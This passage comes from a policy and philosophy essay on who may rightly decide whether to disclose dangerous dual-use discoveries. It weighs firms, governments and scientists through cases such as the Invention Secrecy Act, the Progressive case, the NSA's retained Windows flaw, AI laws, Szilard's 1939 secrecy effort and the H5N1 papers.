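Ordinary research also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. Laboratories store viruses near towns, and chemists invent compounds that later turn out to be poisonous. Science and driving would both stop if nobody could take such risks without a mandate. But drivers mostly impose risks on one another, under rules that everyone knows, and their insurance pays for much of the damage. With a dangerous disclosure, a few people impose a risk on everyone else, often without any rules, and no insurer could cover the damage from a pandemic.

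These differences justify treating serious risks separately, but they are not enough to determine which risks count as serious, so a cautious regulator could apply the word to almost anything.

A second reply is that nobody else has a mandate from the whole world either. Buchanan and Keohane explain that creating one would be hard because the world has no political structure through which people could control a global body, and no worldwide public that regularly discusses its common affairs. The consent of every state would be a poor substitute, because governments that abuse their own people have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring unanimous consent would give tyrannies a veto.

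If lacking humanity's permission disqualifies a firm, it also disqualifies every government and committee, yet somebody still has to decide what to do with the discovery. The conclusion therefore has to be that a private holder may not decide alone when a body with a better claim is available. This is weaker than the original conclusion, but harder for a firm to avoid.

Buchanan and Keohane criticise "duty dumping", their term for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and no one else is acting. A firm makes a similar mistake about rights if it concludes that it may decide for the world because nobody else has offered to.

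A third reply is that refusing to disclose needs less authority than disclosing. This would support Ekins, who gave no orders and put nobody in new danger when he refused to give the White House his data. Anyone else who had the data was still free to act, whereas publishing the list would have decided the matter for all of them.

The reply is good, but it fails when only one holder could give a warning, because that holder's silence then decides for everyone. It also depends on what the holder withholds. Ekins withheld only his list, whereas Piet withheld the warning itself. Withholding dangerous details usually requires little authority, but leaving people unaware of a danger they could avoid requires a great deal.

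### How can the public debate a secret?

The people at risk would have to learn the secret before they could have a say, as would outsiders voting on a disclosure. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson's description of this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), where he writes that people "cannot evaluate some policies and processes because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Chinen gives the example of the Americans who had broken Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor and could not reveal what they had read without losing the ability to read more.

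Thompson argues that the public can debate the rules for keeping secrets without learning the secrets. In his terms, secrecy about a policy requires publicity about the decision to keep it secret. Parents, for example, can discuss who sets the questions for a school exam, who sees them early and what happens to a teacher who leaks them, without reading the exam.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* supports this answer with the idea of content-independent authority. Citizens often have to obey laws they think are mistaken, so they must be authorising a power to make laws within limits rather than the content of each law. If so, they can also authorise decisions whose details they never see, provided they have approved the limits and can hold officials to them.

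The essay distinguishes two kinds of secret. A secret is shallow if people know it exists but not what it contains, like a file marked "classified". It is deep if they don't know it exists. The argument works only for shallow secrets, because officials cannot expect citizens to respect a restriction on access that nobody has told them about.

Some dual-use discoveries are hard to keep as shallow secrets, which are secrets the public knows exist, because the bare fact that something is possible may be the most useful part for an attacker. A rule that described such a discovery would give it away, so the rule might have to cover "certain results that we cannot describe". Voters who approved that would be giving almost unlimited discretion to whoever applied it.

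Even with a shallow secret, approving a rule doesn't help if nobody can tell when officials break it. *Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections are an effective check only if citizens have a right to the information they need to judge performance. For example, the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with classified information about weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists, and Chinen notes that both claims proved false. He adds that secrecy lets a government pass the consequences of bad information on to its citizens while remaining unaccountable for it.

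*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests that officials can publish secrets later, so that citizens can judge them in retrospect. This is easy with exam questions, which are no use to cheats once the exam is over. It also worked for the botulinum toxin, whose genetic sequence was published in 2015, once there was a known treatment. But a method with no known defence may be as dangerous in thirty years as it is today, and more people may have the equipment to use it. In such cases, somebody has to check the decision on the public's behalf while it is still secret.

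Thompson's answer also assumes a government with citizens who can debate its rules. A private firm has no citizens, and its employees may be the only people who know it has rules. A legislature could debate rules for firms, but foreigners at risk would still be left out.

Governments sometimes skip the debate by claiming that secrecy is necessary for survival. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2026) cites Gabriel Schoenfeld, who justified the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, by arguing that self-preservation is the most basic business of a democracy. The post replies that a government which breaks the principles that normally limit its power must be able to name other principles that permit this. That seems right, because an emergency that explains why officials could not consult the public does not show that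 the public had authorised them to act without consultation.

### A test for a firm, a state or a panel

No available body has the whole world's permission, so Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard that real institutions could meet. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They did not require perfect justice, because people disagree too much about what justice requires, and because refusing to support any imperfect institution would leave no institution to make progress towards it.

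Their standard has three main criteria. An institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures. The United Nations failed badly on integrity in its Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, where more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

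An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. It can sometimes be legitimate without meeting them all if the alternatives are bad enough. Because people disagree about what global institutions are for, Buchanan and Keohane also require these institutions to give public reasons for controversial decisions and to let outsiders challenge the terms on which they are accountable. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it.

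A firm or a national government is not a global institution, so the standard needs some stretching. Keohane later adapted it to situations without strong government or a genuine democratic public, and the world as a whole lacks both. Applied to disclosure, it gives roughly this result:

| Criterion | A firm | A state | An expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids serious injustice | Usually | Depends on the state | Usually |
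| Does better than the alternatives | Knows the discovery, but seldom the threats | Can know the threats and prepare defences | Knows the science, but may lack intelligence |
| Keeps to its own procedures | Only while the owner chooses | More likely if courts can check it | More likely if its sponsor cannot dismiss it |
| Answers to those at risk | Hardly at all | To its own citizens, at best | Seldom directly |
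| Lets outsiders challenge it | If it wishes | In a democracy, though less on secret matters | If it publishes its reasons |

The firm does worst, mainly because its good conduct depends on its own goodwill. Philosophers have recently made a related complaint about companies that build AI. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Seth Lazar, 2025) argues that those who control the algorithms through which people deal with one another exercise a power to govern, which needs justification much as political power does. *A Matter of Principle?* (Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, 2025) argues that AI developers need principles they can justify to the people their systems affect, and that those principles should come from fair procedures.

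Both works are about systems in everyday use, whose rules a company can revise after complaints, so they give limited guidance on a disclosure that happens once. If anything, a decision about disclosure needs a stronger justification, because nobody can opt out of the risk from a new virus, whereas someone who dislikes a platform can sometimes leave it, though they lose something by leaving.

A rights-respecting democracy does better than a firm, but it has its own bias. Evans and colleagues point out that people will blame a regulator for an attack it failed to prevent and will rarely thank it for a cure it allowed scientists to develop, so the regulator has reason to exaggerate the dangers and underrate the benefits. They would separate the deciding body from short-term electoral pressure and require stronger reasons for more intrusive restrictions. A state that persistently abuses its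 own people fails the first criterion, however well it guards secrets.

An expert panel could correct some of a firm's ignorance and some of a regulator's bias, but only if it is independent. The biosecurity board that approved the 1918 influenza paper was less independent than it looked, because the National Institutes of Health, which coordinated it, also funded some of the research it assessed and could shape its membership. In 2014 the agency dismissed the board's original members as concern about the safety of such research was growing. Evans and colleagues do not claim that the dismissals were an attempt to silence anyone, but a panel is a weak check on a sponsor that can replace it at will.

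Outsiders will rarely know whether any of these bodies made a good decision about a secret. Buchanan and Keohane suggest looking instead at whether an institution provides the information people need to assess it, and presuming it illegitimate if it persistently refuses. A large firm could report each year how many discoveries it withheld, who reviewed them and how often it rejected the reviewers' advice. Such a report would not describe the discoveries themselves, though a company of a dozen people might reveal something by reporting that it withheld exactly one.

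## Should governments decide?

The White House officials who asked Ekins for his list accepted his refusal, and they probably had little choice under American law. The government can force a private holder to keep a discovery secret, but mainly when the discovery concerns nuclear technology or appears in a patent application. Whether governments should have more power depends partly on how well they have used the power they already have.

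### What a government has that a firm lacks

An intelligence service may know whether anybody is trying to build a particular weapon, and that knowledge can justify disclosure as well as secrecy. In Thomas Douglas's influenza example, the vaccine would save 2,500 lives on average, but a 5 per cent risk of an attack would cause 5,000 deaths on average, so the scientist should not start the project. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average of two situations. Four times out of five, no hostile group wants such a method and the risk is 1 per cent. One time in five, a group does want it and the risk is 21 per cent. A government that knew which situation it was in could allow the project when the risk was low, for a net gain of 1,500 lives, and stop it otherwise. This policy would save 1,200 lives on average, which the scientist would forgo because she cannot tell the two situations apart. The gain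 depends on accurate intelligence, and the claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 show that intelligence can be wrong.

Governments can also enforce a decision. Kennedy could have ignored the biosecurity board's advice on the 1918 influenza paper, but a law backed by a prison sentence would have been much harder to ignore. An order that binds every laboratory in a country also removes the unilateralist's curse there, since the most optimistic laboratory can no longer decide for the rest. And the state usually buys the vaccines and warns the hospitals, so it can time a disclosure to fit those preparations.

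An elected government also has a better mandate than a drug company because voters can remove it, but that mandate comes only from its own citizens.

The most serious objection to letting governments decide is that they want weapons. A small drug company has no use for a new nerve agent, but an army might. Treaties only partly restrain governments. Russia had joined the ban on chemical weapons long before 2018, when the British government says Russian operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

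Even a government with good intentions can lose control of what it holds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* reports that the anthrax mailed to American officials and others in 2001 came from strains held at the US Army's own laboratory for infectious diseases. The main suspect was a senior biodefence researcher there. When a firm hands a discovery to the state for safekeeping, it gives new people access to it, some of whom have the skills to use it.

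Officials also tend to keep secrets longer than they need to. In 1996 the US Department of Energy promised to publish a history of the country's highly enriched uranium, a material used in nuclear bombs. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the department finished the report in 1997 and declassified it in 2001, but still would not release it or explain why. Britain had published the size of its stockpile in 1998. It is hard to trust officials to release a warning promptly if they hold back a history that their own reviewers have cleared.

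### How the state can impose secrecy

The president's ordinary power to classify covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produces for it. Most private discoveries therefore fall outside it. Secrecy News identifies two laws that go further, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and the Atomic Energy Act.

The Invention Secrecy Act now forms a chapter of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. It works like this for a private inventor:

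1. The inventor applies for a patent, and so gives the government a description of the invention.
2. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publication might harm national security, he lets the defence agencies inspect the application. Everyone who sees it signs a dated acknowledgement.
3. If the head of one of these agencies concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent.
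4. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
5. The order lasts for up to a year, but the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency says the national interest still requires secrecy.

No judge has to approve the secrecy order. According to an older copy of the same chapter of the U.S. Code, an inventor who knowingly breaks the order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may also lose the invention. An inventor who obeys can seek compensation, but has to claim it from the agency that asked for secrecy. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

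Some secrecy orders prohibit only export and allow the inventor to disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, while others prohibit all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Patent Office figures in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year and lifted 40, fewer than one in 150 of those in effect when the year began. Lifting so few may be a sign of excessive secrecy, but most orders concern military inventions, some of which may still need protection. Private inventors received 76 of the 674 orders imposed between 2020 and 2024, and none in 2024.

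The Act is a poor tool for controlling dual-use discoveries because it depends on the inventor wanting a patent. If a firm publishes its discovery without applying for a patent, or keeps it as a trade secret, the Commissioner never sees it.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information even if nobody has filed an application. According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried over the Manhattan Project's strict controls in 1946 and created a category called "Restricted Data". Whoever thought of the idea, the category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. If a citizen sketched a bomb design on a napkin, according to Secrecy News, the government could in theory claim the right to seize the napkin.

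### Silex and the classification of private work

In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers. Enrichment makes uranium suitable for power stations and, if taken further, for bombs. The American company USEC bought rights to the process in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data.

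Since 1998 the department's rules had let only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary classify privately generated information, and only in writing and with a public notice. The department adopted these limits after public-interest groups objected to classifying private work at all. In the Silex notice, the first under these rules, the department disclosed that a secret existed and who had imposed it, but not the secret itself. This met Dennis Thompson's demand that the decision to keep something secret be made public.

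Silex was probably not the first privately held technology to receive this classification, although Greenpeace described it that way and Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* repeats the claim. In a later correction, Secrecy News quotes the head of the department's classification office, who remembered at least one other case, also in laser enrichment. His predecessor recalled one from the early 1970s, involving a private company that worked on laser fusion. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission also told anyone working on such separation techniques to notify it once a process was shown to work, so developers had to report a success before they could know whether it was secret.

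Silex is a fairly weak example of a state overriding a private holder, because the owners did not contest the classification. An official called the process "non-adversarial". USEC was a government corporation when it bought the rights, and became private only in 1998. Any company that wants to enrich uranium in the United States needs a federal licence, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its regulators. Nobody knows how a court would have ruled if Silex had refused.

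The deal also required a new agreement between the United States and Australia. Allied governments can settle a shared problem this way if a company brings them together, but a rival country that developed the same process would have no reason to sign one.

Classification kept the details of the laser enrichment process secret without stopping its development. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina that would use it, over the objections of arms-control advocates. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which also objected, they argued that the process could help nuclear weapons spread. A working plant would also show other countries that the process was worth pursuing. The government, which had reasons to want cheaper enrichment, decided both what to keep secret and whether to license the plant.

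### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive a discovery. The US Commerce Department lists goods, software and technical knowledge that need a licence before anyone sends them to certain countries. A holder whose discovery is on the list must apply for a licence, and the department consults other agencies before it decides. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export even if both people are in the United States.

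Export controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can read. A chemist might therefore need a licence to explain a method to a Swiss colleague but not to publish it. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep trade secrets from rival countries, because a published secret gives nobody an advantage, but it makes much less sense if the danger comes from the information being widely known.

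The State Department's separate rules for weapons are stricter. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for printing a plastic gun because putting them online might be an unlicensed export. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The Dutch government also treated publication as an export during the dispute over H5N1 influenza. But export officials can prevent disclosure only if they hear of a discovery before the holder publishes it.

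### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. American judges call a court order that blocks publication a prior restraint, and they presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

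In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted the injunction. The defendants said their material was already public, but Warren disagreed, relying partly on Hans Bethe's sworn statement that the design described in the article did not appear in the public literature. Warren did not believe that the remaining steps to building a hydrogen bomb were easy, because only five countries had one, by his count 26 years after the first successful American test. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but thought the article might let a medium-sized country build one sooner. This is very close to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

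He also compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This reasoning is dangerous on its own, because an official who predicts a large enough catastrophe will always win. But Warren limited the injunction to the technical portions of the article, and he saw no plausible reason why the public needed those to debate nuclear policy. The order therefore comes fairly close to meeting the test that Evans and colleagues would borrow from American constitutional law for the most intrusive controls on research. Under that test, a restriction must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it, and be the least restrictive means available.

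Warren called it the "most vital" difference from the Pentagon Papers case that Congress had passed a law on the subject. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. No comparable law covers information about nerve agents or viruses in general. Federal criminal law forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student does, and a scientist who publishes as a warning has no such intent.

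No higher court ruled on the case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. An injunction against one publisher could not bind others who had worked out the same information. The lawsuit also drew far more attention to the article than the magazine could have alone.

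Warren had considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided that it would only add more opinions. He was impressed by a brief in which the Federation of American Scientists urged the parties to settle out of court. The Federation suggested that research on recombinant DNA might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

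### NSDD-189 and the freedom of fundamental research

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of 1985 favors open publication. At the time, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and universities feared controls on ordinary papers. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from industrial development and research that firms keep to themselves. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. Unclassified research should face no restrictions beyond those already in law.

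The directive gives researchers a fairly clear rule. An official can't just phone a university and demand that it cut a paragraph, as he might if scientists were only required to be careful. The directive also makes the government decide early, because classifying a project is practical before it starts but nearly pointless once a draft has circulated.

One problem for governments is that a dangerous result may come as a surprise. Evans and colleagues cite a report on export controls which found that the "fundamental research" standard had historically covered any life-science research done in an unclassified laboratory for publication in academic journals. If the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions from a funder, the report found it "exceedingly difficult" for regulators to control what they release. In 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that the government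 "has no authority to mandate redaction, restriction, or classification" of a scientific publication outside its ownership or control.

*When All Research Is Dual Use*, the essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the directive as a product of a particular moment in the Cold War. The directive was a bargain between the government and universities, and the essay argues for a new one that includes industry and civil society. It seems right that the original bargain left these groups out. The directive doesn't protect a drug company's unpublished work, yet most of the other controls that might apply to that work were designed for bombs, patents and exports.

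### The flaws a government keeps for itself

Governments make dual-use discoveries too, and how they handle them is evidence of how they would handle other people's. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence for the United States, finds flaws in software that the manufacturer doesn't know about. It can tell the manufacturer, so that everyone gets a repair, or keep the flaw and use it to break into foreign computers. In November 2017 the White House published the procedure for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process:

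1. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either telling the manufacturer or keeping the flaw secret.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement among themselves, a board of agencies votes. It includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Treasury and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security.
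4. An agency that objects to the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the government decides to disclose, it aims to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the software, whether an adversary is likely to find the flaw, whether it can be fixed and how much intelligence it would provide. This procedure is much better than the one Ekins had, because officials who want to attack have to argue with officials whose job is to defend, and no decision to withhold is final.

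But every seat on the board belongs to the government, so nobody represents the manufacturer or foreign users of the same software. The procedure also allows exceptions for some sensitive operations and for flaws that the government obtained under a confidentiality agreement, so an agency may be able to avoid a debate by agreeing to secrecy in advance.

A flaw in Microsoft Windows shows what can go wrong when a government keeps a discovery secret. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used the flaw for more than five years, under an earlier and more secretive version of the process. After somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry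 infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

The attackers deserve most of the blame, and many of the victims had not installed a patch released two months earlier. The NSA may also have prevented a good deal of harm with what it learned in those five years, though outsiders can't check. But American officials exposed the hospitals' patients to a risk for the sake of American intelligence, and those patients couldn't vote in American elections, so they had given the officials no mandate to make that choice.

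Congress now requires an annual report on the process. The first public figures, for the 2023 fiscal year, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws, but not how many it kept secret. Citizens therefore cannot tell whether the process favours disclosure or secrecy, although publishing the number kept secret would hardly help an enemy.

### What American rules on biology now require

A US policy that merged the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the replacement's release to 28 July 2026,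 nearly eleven months after the deadline.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project might meet this definition, an independent review body must advise the funding agency before the project can receive money. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals are of this kind, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements denying it each year. If funded work turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

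An institution that takes federal money for life-science research must also report such work once a year when someone else pays for it. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The horsepox project fits one of the seven listed outcomes, recreating an extinct agent. But Tonix received no federal money, so even now the policy would have been mostly advisory for it. According to the policy, covering all privately funded work would take new legislation.

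The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use a model to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk research from solely technological work. The distinction is easy to apply and leaves harmless modelling alone, but a design can be dangerous to publish even if its creators never intend to make the agent. The White House will also set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

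The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review and tells funded institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but it doesn't forbid publication outright. A cautious university might read its instruction to institutions broadly. Agencies have 180 days from 20 July 2026, until January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. The suspension of funding under the 2025 order continues until they have issued it and the new reviews exist.

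An earlier rule applied directly to AI models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ computing operations, according to Pannu and colleagues. Developers have since built models above that threshold, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

### Laws that depend on a developer's size

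The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or require its withdrawal from the market, but the Act does not stop anyone from publishing a paper about the model. Pannu and colleagues note that models used exclusively for scientific research are exempt. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve only military or national-security purposes, so governments have left out some of the systems in which their own interests are strongest.

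California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm or a serious loss of control, so a test that reveals a dangerous ability may not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

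Both state laws push developers towards publishing more, though California lets them remove details that would endanger public safety or national security. The table shows how each rule affects a private holder.

| Rule | Who falls under it | Must the holder report to the state? | Does it forbid publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants | No, but the application reveals the invention | Yes, after a secrecy order |
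| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone with Restricted Data | Yes for some enrichment work, under the 1972 notice | Yes, in most cases |
| Export controls | Anyone with listed technology | Only by applying for a licence | Usually not, though weapons rules may |
| NSDD-189 | Federally funded fundamental research | No | No; it limits restrictions |
| US biology policy of 2026 | Institutions with federal life-science money | Yes | Not outright |
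| EU AI Act | Mainly developers above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| California's act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, after an incident | No |
| New York's act, from 2027 | The largest developers | Yes, after an incident | No |

A threshold based on computing power is a reasonable way to find the most capable general models without burdening every start-up, but a bad way to find dangerous results. A processor performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a high-end AI chip from 2022, would need about three years to reach 10²³ operations, 300 years to reach 10²⁵ and 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶. Ekins's search took less than six hours. Even if it used far more computing power, software that designs only molecules wouldn't be a general-purpose model.

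### A small firm with a dangerous result

A hypothetical nine-person firm in Ohio uses AI to design a better sheep dip, and the software finds a group of compounds that would be unusually poisonous to people. The firm has no federal funding and doesn't want a patent. The compounds are neither nuclear nor biological, and the model is far too small to fall under the AI laws of the EU, California or New York. None of the laws in the table requires the firm to tell anyone. It may need a licence to send the details to a colleague in Switzerland, but if it decides to post them online as a warning, the government will probably have no clear law it can use to prevent the post in time.

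The same firm is also free to say nothing, even if disclosure would let doctors prepare an antidote. Most of the state's older powers allow it to impose secrecy, but not to make a firm release a warning it has withheld out of fear.

A law could cover the firm by basing the duty to report on the danger of the result instead of the size of the computer. Pannu and colleagues similarly argue against relying on lists of known pathogens when testing biological models, because such lists miss new threats. But somebody in the firm would have to recognise the danger. A vague duty would also flood officials with reports from overcautious chemists, so it should cover only a few severe kinds of harm.

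A firm could be required to tell the government about a discovery without handing it over. It could report that it had found a new class of poison, how confident it was and who might need to prepare, but withhold the list of compounds until officials explained why they needed it. Officials could then compare the report with their own intelligence without the state gaining more possible weapons. Ekins briefed the White House in roughly this way, but after he had published.

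Governments also have a stronger case for ordering a short delay than for imposing permanent secrecy. A 60-day delay, for example, would give officials time to consult people who know the threat, and would do an honest researcher little harm. Officials who want a longer delay should have to persuade a judge, or another body that has no interest in using the weapon, and do so again at regular intervals. The Invention Secrecy Act requires regular renewals, but it lets the agency that wants the secrecy decide whether it is still necessary.

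Finally, a state can often act without controlling what anyone publishes. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, called for a law that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their online orders. Someone who had read a dangerous paper would still have to get an order past that screening. This would help with viruses more than with the sheep dip, and only if sellers in other countries screened orders too.

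## Should the scientific community decide?

If the Ohio firm sent a paper on its sheep-dip compounds to a journal, an editor and a few reviewers would see it, but no official would have to. They could cut details, as the editor and reviewers of Ekins's article did, or reject the paper. Donald Kennedy evidently thought journal editors like him should make such decisions, since he was ready to print the 1918 influenza paper even if the government's board advised against it.

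The scientific community has no leader or defined membership, so leaving a decision to it can mean several things. Colleagues can pressure a researcher, which works if she cares what they think of her. A professional society can adopt a code of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, asks its members to consider whether people will use their work in socially responsible ways, which gives little help to a member who has to decide quickly about a particular paper. A journal can refuse a paper, though the author may take it elsewhere or post it online. A panel of experts can study the paper for weeks, but it can usually only advise.

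Scientists are the best judges of what a paper adds to their field's knowledge, and much of the danger of publishing it depends on that. Their journals, such as *Science*, edited in Washington, and *Nature*, edited in London, also print work from all over the world, so editors can hold back a paper from a laboratory that neither the American nor the British government controls. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that settled procedures would stop laboratories from using the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

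However, a scientist's colleagues usually share her interest in publishing and know as little as she does about who might want the method. A farmer in Malawi also has no more say in choosing the editor of *Nature* than in choosing the head of a drug company.

### Szilard's letter to Paris

Physicists tried to keep a discovery secret among themselves in 1939. That January, news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, a process soon known as fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised that a bomb might be possible if each fission released enough neutrons to split further nuclei. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for those neutrons, and raised the idea of not publishing such results.

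Szilard had no authority over anyone and had to persuade each group separately. Even at Columbia University, where Szilard was working, Enrico Fermi opposed secrecy, though he agreed to abide by the majority view of those discussing it. In March two Columbia teams sent their measurements to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them back.

Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published their results in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month, a physicist allied with Szilard cabled Paris to ask them to withhold further results. They replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. They also complained that a cable Szilard had promised had never arrived. The Columbia papers then appeared, and a second French paper followed on 22 April, which estimated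 how many neutrons each fission released. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision to publish undid everyone else's restraint. The French had reason to doubt that the Americans would stay silent, and would have lost the credit for their discovery if they alone had waited, so their decision was not reckless.

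### Why the 1940 system worked

By the following spring Europe was at war. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that American journals consult a committee before printing papers on fission. The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set one up in 1940. According to Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually passed them round a small group of physicists and then told the editor whether to publish. Smyth called the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful.

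In June 1940, before the system was fully working, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested.

Breit didn't have to persuade every laboratory, because a few journals printed most American physics and a handful of editors could hold back the work of hundreds of authors. The journals also protected authors' claims to priority. When Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues withheld a report on plutonium in January 1941, the *Physical Review* kept it and printed it in 1946 with the original date. Physicists could therefore delay publication without losing credit, which removed one of the main reasons to refuse.

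The war probably mattered as much as the procedure. In October 1939 Joliot-Curie's group, which had turned Szilard down that April, deposited some of its later results in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. By then the danger had become vivid, and French and American physicists feared the same enemy. The government soon hired most of the physicists for war work, and Smyth says that the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to nothing. It is easier to sustain a voluntary system for a year or two, until the state takes over, than for decades.

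Even when scientists succeeded in withholding their fission research, the lack of publications revealed something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people, but about 60 per cent of known human cases have been fatal. In 2011 two research groups reported that they had modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one group and sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, led the other and sent his to *Nature*. America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

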